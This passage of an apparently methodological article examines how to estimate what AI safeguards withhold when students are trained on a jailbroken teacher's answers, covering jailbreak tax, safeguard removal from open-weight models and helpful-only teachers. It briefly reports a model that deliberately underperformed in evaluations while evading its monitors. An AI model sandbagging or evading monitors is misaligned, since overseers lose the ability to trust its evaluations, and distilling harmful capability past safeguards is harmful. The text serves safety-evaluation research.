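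The 40% figure probably overstates how much capability a skilled attacker would lose. Maintaining a jailbreak over many steps is harder than applying it to one question, and the researchers tried only one way of adapting the jailbreaks that must be maintained. The model followed the instructions in those jailbreaks only part of the time. The attack that barely reduced capability on single questions reduced it much more on multi-step tasks, which the researchers attribute to their adaptation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote each chemistry answer in one response, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to the 17.2-point gap. It would be more relevant to an evaluator who trained a student model on records of a jailbroken agent's work.

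### Why size helped in one study and not in the other

*The Jailbreak Tax* tested Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and under most jailbreaks the largest lost about as much capability as the smallest. The later study found that the loss clearly shrank as Claude models became more capable, but the two results don't necessarily conflict.

The two groups of models barely overlap in ability. On biosecurity questions from the same collection, the three Llama models scored 69.5%, 79.2% and 82.8% without a jailbreak, while the Claude models scored from 82.2% to 89.9%. The largest Llama was about as good as the weakest Claude. Greater capability may begin to help at about that level, which the Llama experiment could not have shown.

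The jailbreaks used on Claude and Llama also reduced capability for different reasons. Of the 28 used on Claude, 19 disguised the text of the question or the answer, which gave the model extra work. Haiku 4.5 often failed at this work, but Opus 4.5 managed some of the hardest cases. In a sample of three models, success at the extra work was strongly correlated with getting the answer right (0.79). Most of the other nine jailbreaks had little effect on capability from Sonnet 4 onwards. In the Llama study, the jailbreaks that reduced capability most made large changes to the instructions around the question. A larger model from the same generation was apparently no better at ignoring these changes.

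The two studies also define the loss differently. *The Jailbreak Tax* leaves out questions that the jailbroken model fails to answer in the required form, while the Claude study counts them as wrong. If a weak model becomes too confused to give an answer, its tax therefore rises only in the Claude study, which would make the benefit of capability look larger there.

Trying ten ways of asking, rather than using the same wording for every model, probably also increased the benefit from capability. The simplest request most often worked best for Haiku 4.5, while the strongest models most often did best with a request that guided them through the extra work.

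Some of the decline might come from the tests. A model that finds a test easy can lose some ability and still score almost as well. The loss may have become visible again on the cloning problems.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is older than all five Claude models in the later study, so based on capability alone, its performance loss would probably be closer to Haiku 4.5's or Sonnet 4's than to Opus 4.6's. But those averages include many jailbreaks that give the model extra work. The jailbreak used for the chemistry data seems to reduce performance less, since it had no measurable effect on harmless tasks.

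### A range for the safeguard effect

To see what these losses would do to the estimate, let t be the jailbreak tax on the teacher and p the share of it that reaches the student. If p is 1, a teacher that loses 10% of its performance produces a student that loses 10% of its score. Then J equals U × (1 − pt), and since the safeguard effect E is U minus B,

$$E = \frac{J}{1 - pt} - B$$

If the jailbreak reduces capability by 7.7% and the student inherits the full loss, a J of 50.9 implies a U of 50.9/0.923, or about 55. Subtracting B, which is 33.7, gives a safeguard effect of about 21 points. The table repeats the calculation for other losses, and for a student that inherits only half of the loss.

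| Assumed change in the teacher's performance | U if all of it reaches the student | Safeguard effect | U if half of it reaches the student | Safeguard effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% gain (Claude 3.5 Sonnet on harmless chemistry) | 49.1% | 15.4 points | 50.0% | 16.3 points |
| None | 50.9% | 17.2 points | 50.9% | 17.2 points |
| 7.7% loss (Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning) | 55.1% | 21.4 points | 52.9% | 19.2 points |
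| 24.3% loss (Sonnet 4) | 67.2% | 33.5 points | 57.9% | 24.2 points |
| 33.1% loss (Haiku 4.5) | 76.1% | 42.4 points | 61.0% | 27.3 points |

These rows illustrate how sensitive the estimate is. The lower three apply losses from other models, other jailbreaks and mostly biology questions to a student's score on chemistry tasks, so they are not measurements of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first row uses the right teacher and the right jailbreak, but only harmless questions. It also assumes that the 0.10-point difference is a real gain from the jailbreak, which it may not be. Across the 95% interval for that difference, the safeguard effect would range from about 14 to 17 points.

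For small losses, the correction matters less than ordinary sampling error. The ±10-point interval around the gap, which accounts only for variation in the test answers, is wider than the differences among the first three rows. If the whole loss carries over to the student, the correction reaches 10 points only when the teacher loses about 16% of its performance.

The proportion of the gain that the safeguards remove changes less than the number of points. If R is the measured relative reduction, (J − B)/J, the corrected one is

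$$R + pt\,(1 - R)$$

Correcting for the capability lost to the jailbreak raises the measured reduction of 34% to 39% if the loss is 7.7%, and to 56% if it is 33.1%. A 33.1% loss also makes the effect in points about two and a half times as large. If the loss were about 24% and passed on fully to the student, the safeguards would be removing half of what the student could have learned.

Nobody has measured p for chemistry, and it could fall outside the range of a half to one. Mathematics experiments by Chandra and colleagues suggest how widely it could vary. On competition problems, replacing a quarter of the training solutions with completely flawed ones removed nearly half of the student's gain, so p was about 1.8. On easier word problems, wrong final answers did no harm, which would make p roughly zero. If p were 1.8 for the chemistry student, a 7.7% loss would raise the safeguard effect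 to about 25 points instead of 21.

A percentage loss also depends on the baseline from which the score is measured. Guessing on four-option questions gets 25% right. Haiku 4.5 fell from 82.2% to 55.1% on the biosecurity questions, losing 33% of its score but 47% of its lead over guessing. In the chemistry check, the 0.10-point difference is 3.6% of Claude's score but about 5% of its lead over the untrained student. An evaluator who expects the student's uplift to scale with the teacher's lead over the baseline should use the larger percentage.

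Much of the increase in the lower rows is a change in units, because a jailbreak that reduces capability would also have lowered the test score that counts as 100%. The scores on harmless chemistry, 0.81 for the untrained student and 2.85 for the jailbroken Claude, give a rough idea of the size of this effect. The 21.4 points would become about 19, and the 42.4 points about 25, if measured against an unsafeguarded Claude. The range is then considerably narrower, provided that the jailbreak reduces Claude's performance by the same fraction in the test as in the training data.

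The calculation also assumes that removing the safeguards would not make the teacher less capable, which may not be true of a real unsafeguarded model. In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026), one method of removing safeguards reduced models' scores on general tests by an average of 13.4%, and another by 2.2%. A teacher altered by the first method could produce worse training answers than one under a jailbreak that reduces capability only slightly. J would then be higher than the score of a student trained on the altered teacher's answers.

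The largest losses in *The Jailbreak Tax* cannot apply to the chemistry experiment. A 92% loss passed on in full would put U at over 600%. Answers that bad would hardly have taught the student more than Claude's undamaged answers about harmless chemistry, but J was 17.2 points higher than B. A 33.1% loss is possible, but almost all of the damage would have to be on harmful questions, because the same jailbreak caused no measurable loss on harmless ones.

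Effects of about 15 to 21 points, as in the top three rows of the table, therefore look more likely than those in the bottom two. But a substantial loss on harmful questions remains possible. A loss of 26%, the worst result for Claude 3.5 Haiku, would raise the effect to about 35 points if all of it carried over to the student. The check on harmless chemistry makes a large general loss unlikely, but it can't show whether the safeguard effect is smaller or larger than 17.2 points.

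## Checking the stand-in, or doing without it

An evaluator without an unsafeguarded teacher can still learn a lot about the error in the gap by training more students. Some extra runs measure chance variation, and others measure how the jailbreak changes the training data. The evaluator can also test the whole method on a harmless skill, where they know the right answer.

### Repeating the same run

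The gap between two students means little unless the evaluator knows how much two students trained on the same data would differ. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, faced the same problem in a different experiment. They wanted to know whether safeguards stacked around one model fail on the same harmful requests, because a second safeguard adds little if it misses the same requests as the first. They attacked seven safeguards separately with the same 100 requests and, for each pair, calculated the correlation between which requests got past one and which got past the other. The correlations ran from 0.49 to 0.65, excluding one safeguard that blocked almost everything, which looks like substantial shared weakness.

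But they had also run the same attack three times on the model with no safeguard, and agreement between those runs averaged only 0.62. Agreement between any two safeguards exceeded that level by at most 0.026, while the three estimates of the level spanned 0.094. Agreement between safeguards was about as high as agreement between repeated runs of the attack, so the experiment could not show that any pair shared a weakness. The comparison also depended on the number of runs. After two runs, no pair was above the reference level. The third run lowered the level by 0.038, which put five pairs above it.

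A comparison of students needs a similar reference level, which is how much two students trained on benign data differ from each other. The evaluator can repeat different parts of the experiment to find out where this variation comes from.

| What the evaluator repeats | What stays the same | Variation included |
|---|---|---|
| Grading | The student's answers | The judge's inconsistency |
| Test answers and grading | The trained student | Also what the student happens to write |
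| Training, test answers and grading | The dataset | Also the luck of one training run |
| The whole run | The written procedure | Also the luck of one set of questions and answers |

Alotaibi and Ahmed found that most of the variation in their results came from the attack and little came from the judge. When the judge graded the same request and response twice, it changed its verdict in 4.7% of cases, and two complete gradings of the same responses agreed at 0.93. Unexpectedly, 6.3% of responses changed when the researchers sent identical prompts again with settings meant to remove randomness.

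In the chemistry experiment, the published error for B covers only the first two rows of the table. To cover the third, an evaluator could train three students on each dataset. For example, the benign-data students might score 31%, 36% and 35%, and the jailbroken-data students 48%, 55% and 50%. The averages are 34% and 51%, and the 95% interval for the 17-point gap is about 10 to 24 points. If the benign-data students instead scored 25%, 34% and 43%, and the jailbroken-data students 42%, 51% and 60%, the averages would be the same, but the interval would run from −3 to 37 points. With only one student per dataset, an evaluator could not tell these two cases apart.

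### A benign run under the jailbreak

Kaunismaa and colleagues checked how their jailbreak affected Claude's own score on harmless chemistry, but a student's score could change by more or less than the teacher's. The evaluator can measure the effect on a student directly by having the jailbroken teacher answer the harmless questions from the benign run, then training another student on those answers to get a score B′. Because the questions are the same, the difference between B′ and B shows how the jailbreak affects harmless training data.

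Suppose B is 34% and J is 51%. If the jailbreak changes the value of harmful and harmless answers by the same number of points, the corrected safeguard effect is J minus B′.

| B′ | Effect of the jailbreak on harmless data | Corrected safeguard effect |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | It makes the answers less useful | 21 points |
| 34% | None | 17 points |
| 38% | It makes the answers more useful | 13 points |

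The correction assumes an equal change in points, which may be wrong. If the jailbreak instead removes the same share of what the model learns from each dataset, the corrected effect in the first row is about 24 points.

The evaluator should add this run to the ordinary benign run, not replace it, because the jailbreak may let blocked material into the harmless answers. Both sets of answers should go through the same filters and length limits, and the evaluator again needs to repeat the training. If scores vary between runs by 4.4 points, as they did in the Greek reasoning experiment, training three students on each dataset would estimate the difference between B′ and B only to within about 10 points either way. That is precise enough to detect a jailbreak that ruins the answers, but not the 4-point changes in the table.

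Like the check on the teacher, this one can't detect a teacher that holds back only on harmful questions.

### A rehearsal with a known answer

An evaluator can test how the method handles a forbidden subject by making a harmless subject forbidden. *The Jailbreak Tax* did this with skills such as mathematics, and measured the jailbroken model's own answers but did not train students on them. Kaunismaa and colleagues trained students, but had no unsafeguarded teacher to compare with. Combining the two methods would let an evaluator observe B, J and U together. The procedure below is a proposal for doing this, and its numbers are invented.

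1. Choose an open-weight model as the teacher and keep an untouched copy. It averages 5.0 on a set of croissant recipes graded from 0 to 8, and the untrained student averages 1.0.
2. Train a second copy of the teacher to refuse all questions about croissants and similar pastries. Check that it does refuse, and that it answers other baking questions as well as before.
3. Jailbreak the refusing copy with the method planned for the real evaluation. It now averages 4.6 on the croissant recipes.
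4. Collect three sets of answers. The refusing copy answers questions about permitted baking, and its jailbroken version answers questions about the forbidden pastries. The untouched copy answers those same forbidden questions.
5. Keep croissants themselves out of all three sets, match the sets in number and length, and train several students on each.
6. Grade the students on the croissant recipes. Their averages are 2.2 for permitted baking, 3.0 for the jailbroken answers and 3.2 for the untouched teacher's answers.

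The evaluator can then compare the gap with the effect that the gap is supposed to estimate. The last column repeats the calculation with the jailbroken teacher as the 100% mark, because an evaluator would have no other reference point in the real case.

| Quantity | Untouched teacher as 100% | Jailbroken teacher as 100% |
|---|---|---|
| B | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| J | 50.0% | 55.6% |
| U | 55.0% | 61.1% |
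| Uplift gap (G) | 20.0 points | 22.2 points |
| Safeguard effect (E) | 25.0 points | 27.8 points |

The gap captures 80% of the safeguard effect on either scale. If an evaluator reported the 22.2 points as if they were on the first scale, the estimate would be closer to the true 25, but only because two errors partly cancel.

The rehearsal also measures how much of the teacher's loss reaches the student. The jailbreak cut the teacher's lead over the untrained student by 10%, from 4.0 points to 3.6. The student's score fell from 55% to 50%, or 9% in relative terms, so about nine tenths of the teacher's loss reached the student. The evaluator could use that fraction in the formula for the real experiment instead of assuming a half or one.

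Because J and U come from the same questions, the evaluator can also find out why they differ. The evaluator could train another student on the untouched teacher's answers to only the questions that the jailbroken teacher also answered, with all the training sets cut to the same size. If this student scored 52.5%, half of the 5-point shortfall would come from the jailbroken teacher's refusals and half from its worse answers. The evaluator could fix the first half by covering the missing topics better, but fixing the second would require a better jailbreak.

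The refusal training might itself damage the teacher's knowledge of pastry, and the evaluator would then wrongly attribute the loss to the jailbreak. To check this, the evaluator can reverse the refusal training and train a student on the restored teacher's answers. If that student performs as well as the one trained on the teacher's answers from before refusal training, the refusal training did no lasting damage to the teacher's knowledge.

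#### How far a rehearsal carries over

Detecting an error of 5 points would take about 16 students per dataset if training results varied as much as in the Greek experiment. Using a smaller student would make this many runs practical, but flawed answers may reduce a small student's performance more or less than a large one's. Most of the runs could reasonably use a small student, with a few using the student planned for the real evaluation.

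One rehearsal also covers only one skill, and the result depends on how the permitted and forbidden subjects are related. The evaluator should therefore choose a pair in which the model learns about as much from harmless data as it does in the real experiment. B was about two thirds of J in the chemistry experiment and is 60% of J in the invented example. Three or four rehearsals with different skills would give a range for the error. If the gap captured between 70% and 95% of the effect each time, correcting the real gap would be defensible. If it captured 90% in one rehearsal and 30% in another, the evaluator should not rely on a single correction.

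The weakest part of the rehearsal is the artificial refusal. A model briefly trained not to discuss croissants may respond to a jailbreak very differently from a frontier model whose developer spent months training it not to discuss weapons. Evaluators can make the rehearsal more realistic by using the frontier model itself as the teacher. They can't retrain it, but they can instruct it not to discuss certain pastries, jailbreak it, and compare its answers with those it gives without the instruction. This uses the actual teacher and perhaps the actual jailbreak, although an instruction is probably easier to overcome than trained refusal.

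Neither version shows whether the frontier model holds back on dangerous questions. However, the evaluator could train the refusing copy to hold back itself, by giving vague quantities whenever a jailbreak gets it to discuss a forbidden pastry. Its harmless recipes would look normal and B′ would match B, but J would fall. The size of that fall would indicate how large an error the other checks can miss.

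### Using a helpful-only teacher

A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by replacing the jailbroken teacher with a helpful-only one. The student's score then comes close to U, and the evaluator subtracts B as before.

Developers already use such models to test dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a report on the company's tests before release, defines the helpful-only version as one that "does not include any safeguards". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes the helpful-only version as having "reduced safety training". The two descriptions may mean the same thing in practice. But if some safety training remains, the teacher may still avoid certain questions or answer them cautiously, and U would be too low.

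The system cards also show why a developer would want a helpful-only version. In July, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on a simulated influence campaign. The fully trained model refused, so its result revealed little about its ability. The helpful-only version took part but performed well below the level needed to run such a campaign on its own. The helpful-only Mythos 5.1 did much better on this kind of test, scoring in a range that Anthropic associates with one of its risk thresholds. Anthropic still called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated, with strong models reaching its ceiling, and the campaign's targets were simulated. Even with a better teacher, part of the difference between U and B would disappear if the students in a distillation experiment scored near the top of the scale.

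A helpful-only version can also differ from the released model in ways unrelated to safeguards. Anthropic takes snapshots of a model at various points in training, and a version based on an early snapshot might lack skills that the final model has. The developer can check for this by giving both versions the same harmless questions and training a student on each set of answers. If the two students differ, the versions are not a matched pair, and the developer should use the helpful-only version's harmless answers for B as well. That comparison misses any effect the released model's safeguards have on its harmless answers, so both results are worth publishing.

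Even a model that never refuses might underperform. OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors and found that the model could deliberately do badly in evaluations without detection. Because OpenAI was testing what the model can do under pressure, the result isn't evidence that it underperforms on its own, and Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no such behaviour in Mythos 5.1. But if a helpful-only teacher did hold back, the safeguard effect would look too small, as it does with a poor jailbreak. A helpful-only teacher's score is a better estimate of U, but it isn't guaranteed to be accurate.

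Outside evaluators sometimes get access to a helpful-only model. Anthropic, for example, has them test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Evaluators with only brief access could collect the model's answers and train the students later, if the developer lets them take the data. The developer probably shouldn't allow this for dangerous subjects, but it could instead train the students itself, using questions the evaluator supplies, and let the evaluator grade the results.

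A developer could also make the stand-in more useful to outsiders by running all three datasets once and publishing the difference between U and J. If the helpful-only run scored 56% and the jailbroken run 51%, outsiders would know that this jailbreak lowers the student's score by 5 points with this teacher. They could not reuse the figure for long, because *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* found that the amount by which jailbreaks reduce performance changes with the model's capability.

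#### Models with fewer safeguards

Some organisations that aren't official evaluators can get a model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards that let the company offer it to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

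Comparing students trained on each model's answers would show what Fable's additional safeguards withhold, but not the effect of all the safeguards, because Mythos has safety training too. One passage of the *System Card* for version 5.1 describes Mythos as having no safeguards, but another calls its safeguards "more permissive", and Mythos refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Since Mythos would refuse many of the most dangerous questions, the difference between the students would probably understate the full effect of the safeguards.

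### Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model

With an open-weight model, the evaluator can create the missing version. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, software from the research group FAR.AI, does this and estimates effective dangerous capability as

$$\text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

where accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of related but harmless knowledge, and compliance is the share of dangerous requests that the model answers.

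FAR.AI applied it to Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology test rose with model size from about 55% to 85%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but it raised compliance from under 5% for most of the original models to as much as 95%. For a model with 85% accuracy, a rise in compliance from 5% to 95% raises the product from 0.04 to 0.81, so almost all of the measured gap comes from compliance. Llama 3.3 70B, the student model in the chemistry experiment, was an exception because it complied much more often even with its safeguards in place.

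The product can be wrong even if both measurements are right. Suppose a model refuses half of a set of baking questions, and would get half of the full set right if it refused none. The product is 25%. But the model gives correct answers to 50% of the set if it refuses only the questions it would get wrong, and to none if it refuses only those it would get right. Guessing also inflates the score. A model with no relevant knowledge that guesses on every question would get about 25% on a test with four options, so its effective dangerous capability would be 0.25.

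The method of removing the safeguards matters too. Further training on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers lowered the quality of the Llama models' answers to harmless trivia questions, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Editing the weights directly caused almost no loss. The multiple-choice test did not reveal this difference, so an evaluator who relied on it alone might pick the method that damages the model.

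This toolkit measures what a person could get by asking the model directly. To measure what another model could learn, the evaluator would use the versions with and without safeguards as two teachers and train a student on each. Removing the safeguards with the more damaging method would make U too low. The evaluator could also jailbreak the intact version to measure B, J and U for a model with its developer's own refusal training. This test would be more realistic than teaching a model to refuse questions about croissants. If the subject were dangerous, the test would also produce dangerous training data, so the evaluator should run it only in a secure laboratory.

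### Pairs of models that differ from the start

A researcher who trains models from scratch doesn't have to remove anything. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested filtering a model's original training data as a safeguard. They trained one model with 6.9 billion parameters on unfiltered text and others on versions of the same text without documents related to biological threats. All the models had the same design and processed 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models saw some documents more than once.

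The unfiltered model is a real example of the missing case, because it never had the safeguard and no jailbreak or later alteration can have damaged it. The filtered models did much worse on the removed subject, scoring no better than chance on a fill-in-the-blank version of a biology test. They were also hard to teach the subject afterwards, with up to 300 million tokens of related text. The researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities.

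Even with a true pair, the size of the difference depended on the test. The filtered models kept more of their score on ordinary multiple-choice questions, perhaps because a model can often pick the right option without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues also chose to remove too much rather than too little, and their stronger filter took out 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. Those documents included harmless biology, and its removal must account for some of the difference between the models.

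Few organisations can afford to train even one such pair, let alone enough pairs to measure chance variation. The models are also much smaller than a frontier model, and the results concern filtered data. They don't measure how much knowledge refusal training or output classifiers withhold, because a model with those safeguards still contains that knowledge.

The pair could still be useful for studying distillation. Training one student on each model's harmless answers and comparing the two students would show whether filtering a teacher's knowledge also reduces what its harmless answers teach. Safeguards that only block harmful answers can't reduce what the harmless ones teach.

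### Harmless answers with and without classifiers

In the classifier experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues, the students scored 49.0% with the classifiers and 47.2% without them. This experiment seems to supply the missing teacher without safeguards. If the unguarded system stood in for that teacher, the safeguard effect would be about zero, which seems to contradict the gap of 17.2 points.

The two results compare different things.

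| Teacher | Student trained on harmless answers | Student trained on harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded by classifiers | 49.0% | Not measured |
| Without the classifiers | 47.2% | Not measured |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.7% | 50.9%, using a jailbreak |

The 17.2 points are the difference between the columns in the last row, and estimate how much more a student learns from harmful answers than from harmless ones. The 1.8 points are the difference between the first two rows of the harmless column, and show only whether the classifiers made the harmless answers less useful. Both students in that comparison come from benign runs and did not learn from the answers the classifiers are meant to block, so the comparison does not involve U.

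If a student trained on an unsafeguarded version of this teacher's answers scored 65%, for example, the safeguard effect would be 16.0 points with the classifiers and 17.8 without them. If it scored 50%, the effects would be 1.0 and 2.8 points. The effects differ by 1.8 points in both cases, so we can't use that difference to tell which case is closer to the truth.

The students that scored 50.9% and 49.0% had different teachers, so the two-point difference between them doesn't show how much safeguards withhold. The unguarded system in this comparison was Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which is newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same procedure for harmless data produced 47.2% with the newer model and 38.8% with the older one. A student trained on the newer model's harmful answers would probably also have scored higher than 50.9%.

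The comparison is still useful to a developer deciding whether classifiers protect against distillation from harmless answers. A company can run it easily, as can an outsider with access to both configurations. Its main bias here comes from using two different question sets. Sampling error is also large. If both scores have a standard error of 3.6 points, the classifiers could have lowered the student's score by as much as 8 points without the experiment detecting it. A cleaner version would ask both systems the same questions and keep every answer, so that questions refused by only one system count as part of the difference.

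### What a report of the gap should state

Published evaluations often leave out details readers need to judge them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checks three of the most detailed developer reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests.

An evaluator may not even know which model is the teacher. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. It switched to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through and recorded the switch in a separate log instead of in its response. The testers scored the tasks Fable completed alone separately from those that involved both models. An evaluator who collected training answers without reading such a log could attribute one model's answers to another.

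Most of what a report should state requires no dangerous detail. The jailbreak, the harmful questions and the test tasks can stay private if the report gives the following:

- **Models:** the exact teacher and student, the safeguards in force, the dates of collection, and the share of answers that came from any other model.
- **Data:** how the evaluator chose the harmless subject, how many questions the teacher refused in each run, what each filter removed, and the final number and average length of the answers.
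- **Scores:** B, J and the gap on every task, with the raw scores of the untrained student, the teacher and both trained students, and the gap both in points and as a share of J.
- **Uncertainty:** the number of training runs, the spread between them, and which sources of variation the interval covers.
- **Target:** what an unsafeguarded teacher would have answered, including whether its data would cover the test items and what kind of prompt it would receive.
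- **Bias:** what the evaluator measured about the jailbreak's cost, on which subjects and with which model, followed by the likely direction of the remaining error and a range for the safeguard effect.
- **Alternatives:** the gap with a second reasonable harmless dataset, and the result of any rehearsal or helpful-only run, even if it disagrees with the main estimate.
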